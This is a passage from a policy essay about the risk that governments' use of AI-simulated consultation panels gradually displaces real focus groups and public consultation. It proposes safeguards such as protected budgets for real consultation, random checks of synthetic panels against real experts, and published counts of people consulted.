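A ministry may adopt a synthetic panel to prepare for its focus groups and still end up without them. Suppose it holds ten focus groups a year and rehearses each one with the panel. When its budget falls, it cancels the two on the least controversial subjects because the rehearsals have already covered them. After a few more cuts, only the rehearsals are left, although nobody decided to replace the public. eWEEK attributes this drift to convenience, with simulated consultation gradually crowding out slower kinds of engagement.

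There is already pressure to consult less. In March 2026, the UK government announced a higher bar for putting new consultation duties into law, after a pilot found 131 consultation requirements in just ten pieces of legislation (*Ministers rip up consultation culture*). It plans to use AI to find more of these requirements, not to simulate the people consulted, and it accepts that consultation is necessary when a policy affects a wide range of groups. Dzimwasha and Hodgkin, in *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, support the review but argue that good policy still requires meaningful engagement.

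When asked what the higher bar for consultation would be, the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said departments should consult only when it is "the most effective tool for good policymaking" (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). A cheap simulation could easily beat a consultation on that test if officials count only the information each provides. The test leaves out affected people's claim to be heard. Sellers already make this comparison. The PSC promotes synthetic users for choosing between policy options and notes that this traditionally takes new rounds of engagement or lengthy analysis.

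Drift is also hard to reverse. Novelli and colleagues argue that staff who stop running live groups lose skills such as telling polite agreement from real support, and can't relearn them during a crisis. They infer this from older research on automation and haven't measured it in political parties. They also concede that an organisation with no tradition of running live groups may gain from a cheap simulation, as Gilbert's four men in Downing Street might have.

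To guard against simulations gradually replacing real consultation, a department could keep a separate budget for consulting real people, which it can't cut on the grounds that a simulation has covered the subject. Before running a simulation, it should also decide whether the policy needs real consultation, so that it can't use a convenient result as a reason to cancel. Where the law requires consultation, the department doesn't have that choice.

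Part of the money could pay for random checks. If a department ran 20 synthetic expert panels a year, it could record their results, pick two at random and put the same questions to real experts. At the earlier estimate of $15,000 in fees for each panel of five experts, the two checks would cost $30,000. They would show how far the simulations differ from real experts on the department's own questions, and would keep its staff in practice at consulting experts. Random selection matters because officials might otherwise check only the panels they expect to do well.

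No government seems to have tried these rules, and a finance ministry could abolish the budget line in a bad year. Publishing the number of real people consulted each year would at least make the cut visible. Singapore's GovTech team, which says it doesn't want Echo to reduce the number of focus groups, could publish that count to show it has kept its word.

On Think Tanks also wants outside funders to pay for the training, secure systems and editing that responsible use of AI requires. Making real consultation cheaper would also reduce the pressure to replace it with synthetic panels. The UK has a tool for sorting real responses, which it plans to offer across government in 2027, and *Consult* (2026) reports that demand already exceeds capacity.

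Some consultations aren't worth protecting, such as the UK government's own example of a department that consulted on how it produces its annual report. A department that thinks a consultation isn't worth the cost can cancel it and say so, if the law allows. Simulating it instead would save hardly any more money and might leave the public believing that officials had consulted someone.
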